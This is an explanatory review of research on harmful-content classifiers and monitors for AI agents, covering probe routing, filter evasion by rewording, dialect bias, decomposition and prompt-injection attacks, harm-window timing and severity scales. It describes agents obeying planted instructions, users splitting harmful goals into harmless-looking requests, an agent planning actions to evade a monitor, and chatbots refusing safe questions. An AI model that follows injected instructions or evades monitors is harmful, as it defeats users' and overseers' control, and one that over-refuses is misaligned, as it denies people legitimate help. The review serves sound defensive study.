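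In a simple model, the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes cases follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.95 standard deviations apart to give an AUROC of 0.916. Suppose the test set is balanced. Among the 10% of cases with scores closest to the median, half are high-stakes, so the second stage has many errors to correct. Among the top-scoring 10%, about 99% are high-stakes, so reviewing them changes almost nothing.

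Suppose the same probe scored the first section's example, in which 100 of a million conversations are harmful. The 100,000 conversations nearest the median score would contain between one and two of the harmful ones, fewer than the ten in a random 100,000. The 100,000 with the highest scores would contain about 75. High-stakes conversations are far more common than weapons requests, but the result is nearly the same if they make up 5% of traffic. Sending on the conversations nearest the median would then include about 2% of the high-stakes ones, while sending on those with the highest scores would include about 68%.

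Reviewing the least certain cases makes sense, but median routing doesn't find them when harm is rare. A case is most uncertain when it has an even chance of being harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a conversation in this model would have to score 5.7 standard deviations above the average harmless one to reach even odds, and a million conversations would probably not include one that high. The least certain cases are therefore the ones with the highest scores. Median routing doesn't send these cases to review, so nobody corrects the probe's false alarms either.

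McKenzie and colleagues say in an appendix that they would not recommend the rule for a deployed system, but for a different reason. They say a real operator would use a high-stakes score to flag cases for further processing, not as the final answer. The experiment is still good evidence that a probe and a language model make different mistakes and do better together. Even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the combined score, although a prompted model of the same size lowered it.

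### Words that raised and lowered the score

The team wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find the probe's weak points. In one, a user asks whether it was very wrong to have collected a food delivery through some emergency exit doors. The probe classed this prompt as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency".

Other wording sometimes lowered the score of prompts that really were high-stakes. Examples include humour, ethical-sounding words attached to a crime, and a long harmless request placed before a harmful one. McKenzie and colleagues noticed in the training data that playing down an injury as "minor" could also lower the score.

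Part of the reason is that this is an attention probe, like one of those Google tested, so it gives some tokens more weight than others. In one published example, the dangerous word scored high, but most of the weight fell on the words describing a respectable purpose, and the probe classed the request as low-stakes.

These hand-picked examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. More reassuringly, the paper also reports that probes trained only on messages in one tone, such as angry ones, did about as well on the other tones, and the same was true across the four languages. Specific words and framings seem to cause the failures more than general tone does.

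Sometimes the wording gives no sign of the stakes. The probe missed several routine requests in ToolACE, such as looking up a stock price, that mattered only because the model was supplying live data for trading.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven open-weight models. They trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but on two collections of harmful prompts not used in training, they classified only between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful.

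Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with innocent content but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased the same sentences, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had mostly learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words.

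McKenzie and colleagues' probe performed much better on unfamiliar data than Wang and colleagues' did, and the training sets probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so a probe could tell them apart by format alone. McKenzie and colleagues prevented this by using pairs matched for tone, length and style. The measures also differ. If all the scores drift past a fixed threshold but keep their ranking, accuracy falls sharply while AUROC doesn't change.

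### Why such triggers are easy to evade

The severity of a request depends on what someone could do with the answer. If a classifier's score depends partly on alarming words, the sender can usually lower the score by asking for the same thing in milder words.

The sender also only has to get past the first stage, since the second reviews only the cases that the first escalates. In the bell-curve model above, a threshold that escalates 10% of traffic catches about 75 of 100 harmful cases. If senders learned to word their requests to score one standard deviation lower, the same threshold would catch about 37. Ordinary users would still write as before, so the escalation rate and the false positive rate would barely move, and the operator would have no sign of the change.

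People who aren't trying to hide anything keep using the plain words, so a frightened person describing an emergency still gets a high score. Someone who has thought about the filter can avoid a high score by choosing different words. The longer a word-sensitive filter is in use, the more its flags will tend to come from people who are candid or careless.

One reply is that disguising a request enough to get it past a filter may also make the answer worse, as happened with the disguises that lowered Claude's science scores. This argument works well for heavy disguises, which force the model to work through a code or reassemble scattered pieces, but it is much weaker for a joke or a reassuring phrase, which leaves the request intact for the model to answer in full. Neither McKenzie and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether the wording that lowered their probes' scores also made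 the answers worse.

Another reply is that a model that reads for meaning is harder to mislead. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed. The models evidently have information that the probes don't use. But the check covered only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, not the reworded sentences or the safe questions with alarming words, so it doesn't show that the models would resist the cues that fooled the probes.

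*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) has more direct evidence. It reworded English instructions, using typing mistakes, several writing styles and a human paraphrase, and counted how often guard models changed their verdicts. For general-purpose guards, rewording raised the rate of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points over a placebo condition. For two guards built to monitor agents, the increases were 1.8 and 3.5 points. Polite, wordy phrasing changed the false positive rate of some small guards, but in no consistent direction, lowering one guard's rate by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3.0. Translating the instructions into other languages had a larger effect than rewording them on every guard that was affected at all.

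A language model that reads a whole request seems to judge it fairly consistently when people rephrase it in good faith. Deliberate disguise is harder to handle, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed only half as many of Google's disguised requests as the probe did. This supports having a second stage that reads for meaning, but for disguised requests to reach it, an operator has to either lower the first-stage threshold and pay for more reviews, or make the first stage less dependent on wording.

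### Tests that keep the words and change the meaning

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on wording by writing pairs of sentences that share alarming words but differ in meaning. The standard set for hate speech is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which has 3,728 short cases in 29 categories. Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one. For example, a sentence saying that some group deserves to die is paired with one saying that nobody in that group does.

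Perspective, a commercial scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of explicit statements of hatred in *HateCheck*. It also wrongly flagged 96% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, 84% of those that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 72% of those in which people used a reclaimed slur for themselves. It cleared 98% of harmless swearing, presumably because swearing is common in ordinary text. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, got 96% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged very little overall, catching just 7.9% of the explicit hatred.

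In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to chatbots. They wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts. With the standing instructions Meta supplied at the time, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. A Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions but answered more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

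Newer guards vary widely on such tests:

- A classifier described in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) is far smaller than Llama Guard 2 and 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guards, but scored higher than both on the *XSTest* questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.9 out of 100. A cheap first stage therefore doesn't have to rely on alarming words.
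- The guard in *IndicGuard* (2026), built for Indian languages, refused none of the safe questions. It also rejected only 58.6% of the unsafe ones, so on the first figure alone it would look perfect.
- *Safety Reconstructed* counted false alarms on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on AI systems. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard rose from none to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma flagged none at any level.
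- *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences against jailbreaks refused safe prompts more often when the wording was sensitive, and that defences using rule-based checks were the most prone to this.

The most thorough recent test is again on hate speech. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five open systems on *HateCheck* and its multilingual successor, which together cover eleven languages. They measured how often each system flagged harmless look-alikes and missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults.

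| System | Look-alikes flagged, English | Implicit hate missed, English | AUROC, English | Implicit hate missed, romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% | no score to rank | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.73 | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 40% |

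In English, the toxicity classifier was barely better than chance at ranking implicit hate above the look-alikes. The larger guards did much better but fell well short of individual English-speaking annotators, whose accuracy averaged over the two kinds of case was 99%. PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard rank the English cases about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds. At its threshold, PolyGuard misses 1% of the implicit hate and flags 61% of the look-alikes. That many false flags would be intolerable in a system that deleted posts automatically, but the setting would suit a first stage, where a low miss rate matters more.

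The larger guards had no advantage in Arabic or in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), where all three guards ranked cases only slightly better than chance. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless look-alikes in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but this was because it didn't react to much of the text, and it also missed 77% of the implicit hate. A report that gave only false positives would therefore make it look as if the guard treated these speakers best.

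Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still judge largely by form. The researchers all work for or advise a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, and they declare this interest. The guards were also built for a different task, checking requests to chatbots. Some of the English shortfall may come from the test set, which kept only cases on which annotators agreed. The test's design is a less likely explanation for the gap between English and romanised Hindi, because native speakers told the Hindi cases apart with 92% accuracy.

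One remedy is to put such pairs into the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports training a guard on harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt that covers the same topic and shares as many of the alarming words as possible. Each harmless prompt has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, journalism or law. This pairing should stop the guard from treating a word as proof of harm. It could also teach the guard that mentioning journalism makes a request safe, a weakness close to the one that reassuring language exposed in McKenzie and colleagues' probe. The developers partly address this risk by keeping usable instructions out of the harmless prompts, so the guard can learn to look for such instructions instead.

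### Dialect and false flags

Some people trigger a wording-based filter just by writing as they normally do. The best-studied case is African American English. Sabadin and colleagues review research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

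Newer models still show the pattern. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles and used African American annotators fluent in the dialect to judge which of the dialect-heavy tweets were angry. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. A first stage that responds to an angry tone would make the same error, even though anger isn't the same as harm.

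Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold, because a single cut-off looks neutral but turns biased scores into unequal treatment. A limit on the overall false positive rate doesn't prevent this. Suppose a tenth of harmless traffic is in a dialect that the first stage wrongly flags 2.4 times as often as the rest, the ratio in the anger study. An operator could meet a 5% overall limit while flagging 4.4% of harmless messages outside the dialect and 10.5% of those in it.

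In a cascade, the second stage can clear these extra flags, so they need not lead to a penalty. But reviewers still read more of one group's private conversations. If the reviewers also misread the dialect, they confirm the first stage's mistakes, and the operator may then train the next classifier on their decisions.

Raising the threshold for the affected dialect would reduce false flags but also leave undetected more of the abuse that its speakers receive, including from one another. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of error for every language and dialect. They estimate that it takes about 200 test cases per group to detect that one group has a false positive rate of 20% when the others have 10%, and about 800 if that group's rate is 15%.

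## Judging an agent's actions instead of the text around them

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a message or calls a tool such as a web browser or an email account, reads the result and continues. An operator can judge an agent's actions as well as its words, while a chat filter has only words to judge.

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built their benchmark around this idea, covering two kinds of misuse. In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and the agent completes them without recognising the goal. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent will read through a tool, such as an email, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. The harmful text comes from a different place in each case, but the harm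 happens only when the agent acts. Pramod and colleagues therefore argue that a *monitor*, a separate system that reads the transcript and flags harm, should judge the agent's own messages.

### The harm window

Most tests of monitors ask only whether the monitor flagged a harmful transcript. This benchmark also asks when, and marks three points in each harmful transcript:

- E, the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action
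- O, the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal
- X, the tool call that carries out the goal

The *harm window* runs from E to X. In one 72-message example, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data. At message 14, the agent drafts a deceptive email to staff. The draft does no harm until it is sent, so the window opens at message 25 (E), when the agent commits to sending it. The agent later logs in with a stolen password, commits to passing on the data at message 67 and sends it at message 68 (X), which closes the window. A first flag at message 14 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

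Let t* be the first message whose score reaches the threshold. The monitor's objective is to

maximise P(E ≤ t* ≤ X | harmful), subject to P(any flag | harmless) ≤ α.

This is the Neyman-Pearson approach with a time limit. Pramod and colleagues cap the false positive rate (α) at 10%, and they count a harmless transcript as a false positive if it contains any flag. Ordinary recall is the sum of the early, well-timed and late shares, but they give credit only for the well-timed share.

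### Content and conduct

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. For the divided goals, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful goals that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless tasks with the same structure. They made a harder version of each harmful transcript by mixing in unrelated harmless requests. Another 1,644 transcripts copy a harmful one up to some point, after which the agent refuses. The 2,828 injection transcripts continue recorded agent runs from a public benchmark. In 1,881 of them the agent obeys the planted instruction, and in 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

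The team tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general-purpose language models and three used guard models. Four of the prompted ones, all running on Google's Gemma 4 26B, show the main result:

| Monitor | What it scores | AUROC, divided goals | AUROC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's action in that message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Whole history, content | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
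| Whole history, action | The agent's latest action, with the history as context | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Extracted quotations | Passages about the agent's conduct that an earlier model call picked out | 0.953 | 0.990 |

Judging content worked slightly better than judging actions on divided goals, but barely better than guessing on injected instructions. The same content prompt had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.71 with the other eight models that ran it. In a closer comparison, Pramod and colleagues took a content prompt from earlier research, added the agent's messages to its input, and asked about the agent's latest action instead of the tasks. AUROC on injected instructions rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6 27B.

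The content monitor fails because every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it. Gemma gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless transcripts.

The test therefore measures whether a monitor can detect that the agent obeyed, not just that an attack arrived. In ordinary traffic, few emails contain planted instructions, so a monitor that flagged every planted instruction might flag few harmless runs. But the content monitors were poor at detecting these instructions too. Those with a usable threshold flagged only 16% to 25% of the transcripts in which the agent obeyed. Even when Pramod and colleagues extended the harm window to include the message that delivered the instruction, the first flag fell inside it in only 5% to 8% of those transcripts. Most of the flags came before the instruction arrived.

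Guard models also did worse on injected instructions than on divided goals. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.913 on divided goals and 0.803 on injected instructions, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.897 and 0.634. Both models sort text into categories of harmful content, and none of those categories covers an assistant that acts on an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy list made no difference on injections.

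A monitor that judges actions still needs context. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that four language-model monitors caught misuse less often when agents carried it out by operating a computer than when it appeared in plainly malicious prompts. In one example, an agent copied a user's pictures into another folder. A monitor that saw only the low-level actions called this harmless, while one that also read the agent's reasoning recognised it as a secret, unauthorised transfer. The action monitor in the Oxford benchmark also did better with the whole history than with a single message.

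### What matched refusals reveal

When an agent refuses a harmful request, the transcript may contain all the alarming text it would have if the agent had complied, but without the harmful conduct. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful transcripts and made a copy of each that ends with a refusal at the point where the agent first committed to harm. The two versions are identical up to that point, so any difference in a monitor's scores comes from the refusal or from what the agent did instead in the original.

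The content monitor on Gemma flagged 95% of these refusals, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. It gave the refusal message itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses, it typically states the problem, for example that the tasks seem to enable fraud, and a monitor asked about the intent of the tasks treats that statement as confirmation.

The action monitor gave the refusal message the minimum score of 1, but it still flagged 47% of these transcripts. All of its flags came earlier, while the agent was preparing and before it had committed to anything the labels count as harmful. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the refusals, reacting to conduct that hadn't yet become harmful.

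Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how the operator uses them. If a flag stops the agent, nothing is gained, because the agent was about to refuse anyway. If a flag sends the account to review, a user who has spent twenty messages assembling a fraud may well deserve attention even though the agent finally declined. OpenAI reviews accounts on this basis. In either case the flag uses review capacity, which a limit set on ordinary harmless traffic doesn't account for.

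### Timing scores and ordinary recall

On divided goals, the monitors flagged most harmful transcripts but seldom inside the harm window:

| Monitor (Gemma 4 26B) | Flagged at any time | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold set on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole history, content | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole history, action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
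| Extracted quotations | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The middle column overstates the monitors' performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose those thresholds using the same transcripts on which they measured the result. When they set thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, the single-message monitor overtook the whole-history action monitor. It stayed ahead, by 33% to 26%, when they averaged over 500 random choices of those transcripts. The action monitor's advantage in timing is therefore much less certain than its advantage in telling obedience from refusal.

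Nearly all the uncredited flags were early. Late flags, which come after the harm is done, occurred in at most 3% of harmful transcripts. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one had no harmful content behind it.

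The content monitor got a very low score partly because it rates users' messages as well as the agent's. It often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early to count. Moving each such flag to the agent's next message raised the monitor's best-threshold score from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

An early flag that stops the agent still prevents the harm, and the false positive limit restricts how many harmless runs the monitor interrupts, so ordinary recall is arguably the more useful figure for automatic blocking. Timing matters more when a person has to review the flag. In the example above, a reviewer who gets the flag at message 14 sees a suspicious draft, but by message 25 the agent has committed to deceiving real people. The earlier flag gives the reviewer less evidence for acting against the user.

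### Harm that exists only in the sum

Suppose a user divides a goal into seven requests, the median in the benchmark, and each is indistinguishable from what harmless users ask. A classifier whose threshold flags 0.1% of harmless messages will also flag 0.1% of these, so it has about a 0.7% chance of flagging at least one of the seven. To catch half of such attacks, it would have to flag 9.4% of all messages, and it would then also flag half of all harmless seven-message conversations. No threshold can separate the attacks from the harmless conversations, because their individual messages look the same.

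The single-message monitor's AUROC of 0.904 means that, in practice, many of the agent's steps in this benchmark look suspicious by themselves. For example, sending staff a deceptive email is harmful whatever the larger goal.

In a harder test, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*) split biology questions that safety-trained models refuse into smaller questions. They did the same with biology questions that those models readily answer, then compared the two sets. Llama Guard 3 distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76.

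Combining weak scores can make detection more accurate. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, an AUROC of 0.60 means that harmful pieces score about 0.36 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. If the scores are independent, the total for twelve pieces has an AUROC of about 0.81. But if the user also sends 108 harmless requests, the total for all 120 has an AUROC of only 0.61, because random variation in the harmless scores makes the difference harder to detect.

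To limit this dilution, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the much smaller fine-tuned guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the benefit depends on a second stage that can relate the prompts to one another.

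Harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably, and the same simple model provides a possible explanation. If the first stage has an AUROC of 0.76 and a user hides twelve harmful pieces among 388 harmless requests, only about four of the twelve would be among the 30 highest scores, and the reader would never see the rest.

Keeping a history for each user also fails when one person spreads the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real campaign, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks. Anthropic identified it by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

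Their monitor is meant to make such connections while the agents are still running. A small language model scores each request for suspicion. The system also converts the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and uses it to assign the request to a cluster of similar ones from all users. A second model call reviews the cluster's most suspicious requests together only if the new request scores high by itself or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if none would alone.

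In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, and each refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. About 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

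Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures above don't clearly show this, but they come from tests with far less harmless traffic than real use. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a hundred times more harmless traffic than in their larger test. Similar requests from unconnected people, such as a class of security students doing the same exercise, could then fill a cluster with moderate scores and trigger reviews of all of them.

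### The cost of reading the history again

A monitor that reads each message once processes N·m tokens in a conversation of N messages with m tokens each. If it re-reads the whole history at every message, it processes

m·(1 + 2 + … + N) = m·N·(N + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 30 messages of 200 tokens, this is 93,000 tokens instead of 6,000. For 300 messages, it is about 9 million instead of 60,000. Scoring only the agent's messages reduces the total but not how quickly it grows.

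Pramod and colleagues also tested having the monitor reason at length before giving a score. With Gemma, this used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised AUROC on divided goals by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and slightly lowered AUROC. Asking the monitor about the agent's conduct instead of the text's content took almost no extra compute and made a far larger difference on injected instructions.

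Using a smaller model to save money is safer when monitoring for divided goals than for injected instructions. The whole-history action monitor kept an AUROC of 0.90 on divided goals even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injected instructions, its AUROC fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

An operator could instead score single messages first and read the history only when one looks suspicious. At the 10% limit, the single-message monitor found 78% of the harmful divided goals, so a cascade using that threshold could find at most 78%. The per-user store and the clusters are compromises that keep a small selection of past messages and trigger a longer reading only when that selection looks suspicious. An activation probe on the agent could avoid much of the re-reading, since the agent has already processed the history to choose its next step, but Pramod and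 colleagues tested only monitors that read text.

### How far the results carry over

The same Gemma model wrote all the new agent messages, refusals and tool results in the benchmark, and no tool ever ran. Gemma was also the monitor in the main results, but using other models as the monitor gave the same overall pattern. Gemma was given the harmful goal when it wrote the divided-goal transcripts, so it might have left clues in them. Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 transcripts without giving it the goal, and AUROC after eight messages hardly changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes clues from that source less likely, but there could still be others, such as subtle differences between the tool results in harmful and harmless runs.

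The timing scores also depend on labels from a language model, and no person labelled any of the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 marked where harm began in the divided-goal transcripts, and found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 that were supposed to be harmful. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same transcripts, it chose exactly the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27.

There is some evidence that judging actions makes rewording less useful to an attacker. Pramod and colleagues had a model rewrite the text of 40 flagged injection transcripts and 40 flagged divided-goal transcripts, with up to five attempts at each. At its 10% threshold, the action monitor missed one of the rewritten divided-goal transcripts and none of the injection ones. But the rewriting model couldn't change the agent's actions, and a real attacker can ask for different ones. For comparison, Pramod and colleagues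 cite SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), in which the agent is the attacker and plans its actions to avoid notice. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of its 40 attacks.

The benchmark's 10% false positive limit is about a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic used to calibrate its classifiers. Part of that gap may come from what each rate counts. A harmless transcript in the benchmark has about seven exchanges, so a classifier that flagged 0.1% of exchanges independently would flag about 0.7% of transcripts. The 10% limit would still be about fourteen times as high.

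Most of these monitors can't simply use a stricter threshold. If a monitor gives 3% of harmless transcripts the top score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 3% of them. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three core monitors and the two threats had no usable threshold. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave one whole-number score per message, flagged about 14% of harmless divided-task transcripts at a threshold of 9 and none at 10. Staying within the limit required a threshold of 10, which reduced recall to 55%.

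## Severity scales for harmful content and how far raters agree

The monitors in the Oxford benchmark scored each message from 1 to 10. This kind of score can represent at least three things: the probability that content breaks a rule, its severity, or its *reach* (the number of people it affects).

Suppose a platform has time to review only one of two cases. One is an advert for fake concert tickets that 200,000 people will see. The other is a private message from an adult to a child that may be grooming, an attempt to win the child's trust to abuse them.

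| | Ticket advert | Message to a child |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it breaks a rule | 95% | 20% |
| Harm per person, if it does | $0.05 | $1,000,000 |
| People affected | 200,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm | $9,500 | $200,000 |

The advert ranks first by probability or by reach, but the message ranks first by severity. The message's expected harm, which is the product of the three numbers, is about 21 times the advert's.

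That result depends on measuring severity in units that can be multiplied. If the platform gave the advert a 1 and the message a 5 on a five-point scale, the products would be 190,000 and 1, and the advert would come first. In dollars, the message is 20 million times as bad for each person affected, but on the five-point scale it is only five times as bad.

The loss L in the first section's cost rule combines severity and reach. When the harm comes from seeing the content, only future viewers count, because a review can't undo what earlier viewers saw. The cost rule also requires the probability of harm, but a classifier trained on a platform's rules estimates the probability of a violation, and some violations, such as spam, can do very little damage.

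### What makes one harm worse than another

For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people over ten months about how they judge severity. Forty were experts, mostly in content policy and moderation, and twelve were ordinary social media users. Each person also sorted 20 cards from most to least severe, with ties allowed, and explained their choices aloud. The cards named kinds of content, such as hate speech, hard drug sales or spam, which the researchers had condensed from 66 rules on eleven platforms. The researchers showed no real posts, because some would be traumatic to see and others illegal to possess. Within each group of participants, they drew themes from the early interviews and tested them in the later ones.

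Participants described four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to reputation or relationships) and financial. Most thought physical harm could be the most severe, but one act often causes several types. Sharing someone's sexual images without consent, for example, can cause distress, stigma and job loss.

The abstract lists eight factors that change how severe a harm seems, and the paper describes a ninth, the medium. The factors' definitions suggest which ones a reviewer could judge from the content alone.

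| Factor | How it affected severity | Participants who raised it | Readable from the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Usually worse for the target than for a viewer | all | Partly, if the content names a target |
| Medium | Many thought images and video worse than text | all | Yes |
| Agency | Worse if the person harmed had no choice | 34 | Rarely |
| Intent | Benign intent mattered most for milder harms | 31 | Only as an impression |
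| Scale | Worse with more victims, or more attackers on one victim | 26 | Partly |
| Urgency | Worse if someone has to act at once | 22 | Partly, as in a live stream |
| Vulnerability | Worse for children, animals and marginalised groups | 22 | Partly, since age may not show |
| Experience | Worse if the rater had lived through something similar | 22 | No, it belongs to the rater |
| Sphere | No agreement on whether public or private harm is worse | 14 | No, but the platform knows |

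Agency and intent came up more often than any other factor except perspective and medium, and both depend on facts about the people involved. Two identical nude photographs can differ greatly in severity if one person agreed to the posting and the other didn't, but a classifier that sees only the photographs can't tell them apart. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) criticises the framework on these grounds and calls for categories based on observable features instead of users' perceptions. Observable categories are easier to train a classifier on, but they leave out much of what the participants thought made a harm severe. A second stage with access to account ages and past contact between users could take some of these factors into account.

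Participants rated content as more severe when it hurt more people at once, but not when that type of content was more common. They rated rare child exploitation as far more severe than everyday spam. An operator who multiplies raters' severity scores by a post's reach may therefore count the size of the audience twice. Asking raters to judge the harm to one affected person would avoid this.

Participants didn't judge severity by whether content was illegal, and even the legal experts agreed on this. Participants disagreed more about how much viewers' own choice mattered. On average, industry experts rated the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as more severe than ordinary users did, partly because some participants reasoned that viewers decide for themselves whether to act on such content.

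Scheuerman and colleagues present these factors as a way to think about severity but didn't measure how much each one contributes to it. Of the 40 experts, 31 worked at just two companies, and Facebook paid for part of the research.

### Severity in eight countries

The same research group then tried to quantify severity. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant imagined seeing 33 of 66 types of harmful content. For each type, they named a fine for the person who posted it and a sum that Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

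Jiang and colleagues capped the most extreme answers, rescaled each person's amounts to a common range and averaged the two sums. When they ranked the 66 types from least to most severe, the results fitted an exponential curve in every country. In the United States, severity grew by about 2.9% per place, doubling roughly every 24 places. The five-point ratings rose almost in a straight line.

The choice of scale can change which case a platform reviews first. On the five-point scale, Americans rated child exploitation imagery 1.88 times as severe as clickbait, compared with almost 15 times when they answered in money. Suppose a platform ranks posts by severity times probability, and has one post that is certainly clickbait and another, with the same reach, that may be exploitation imagery. The second post comes first only if the probability that it is exploitation imagery is above 53% using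 the five-point ratings, or 6.7% using the money ratings.

The factor of 15 is uncertain. To rescale the answers, Jiang and colleagues subtracted each person's lowest amount from all the others, which changes the ratios. If someone named $100, $200 and $1,000, the largest amount was five times the middle one before the subtraction and nine times after it. The two scales also measured different things, since a fine reflects how much the poster is to blame and the five-point scale measured only how upset the viewer would be. The evidence for an exponential curve is also weaker in some countries. India's fitted curve rises only 2.7-fold from the mildest type to the worst, so a straight line would probably fit nearly as well.

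Countries agreed less about which content was worst. The correlation between two countries' rankings, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Overall, content involving vulnerable groups such as children had the most severe median rank, and spam and platform abuse had the least severe. But the ranks of 18 of the 66 types of content differed by at least 33 places between some pair of countries. The ranks of sexualised content involving minors and depictions of self-injury each differed by 45 places.

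Statistical clustering put the countries into five groups, with Brazil and the United States in one and Vietnam and Indonesia in another. These groups are a weak basis for regional rules. The clustering had a silhouette score of 0.13, on a scale where 1 means clearly separated groups, and several pairs of countries from different groups had correlations above 0.8.

Countries disagreed most about content in the middle of the ranking. This is partly because a type can come last overall only if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom, while a type in the middle can rank higher in some countries and lower in others. With only about 100 ratings per type in each country, some neighbouring ranks probably also differed by chance. But operators usually have to set a threshold in the middle of the ranking, where a single global severity order would misrepresent many users' views.

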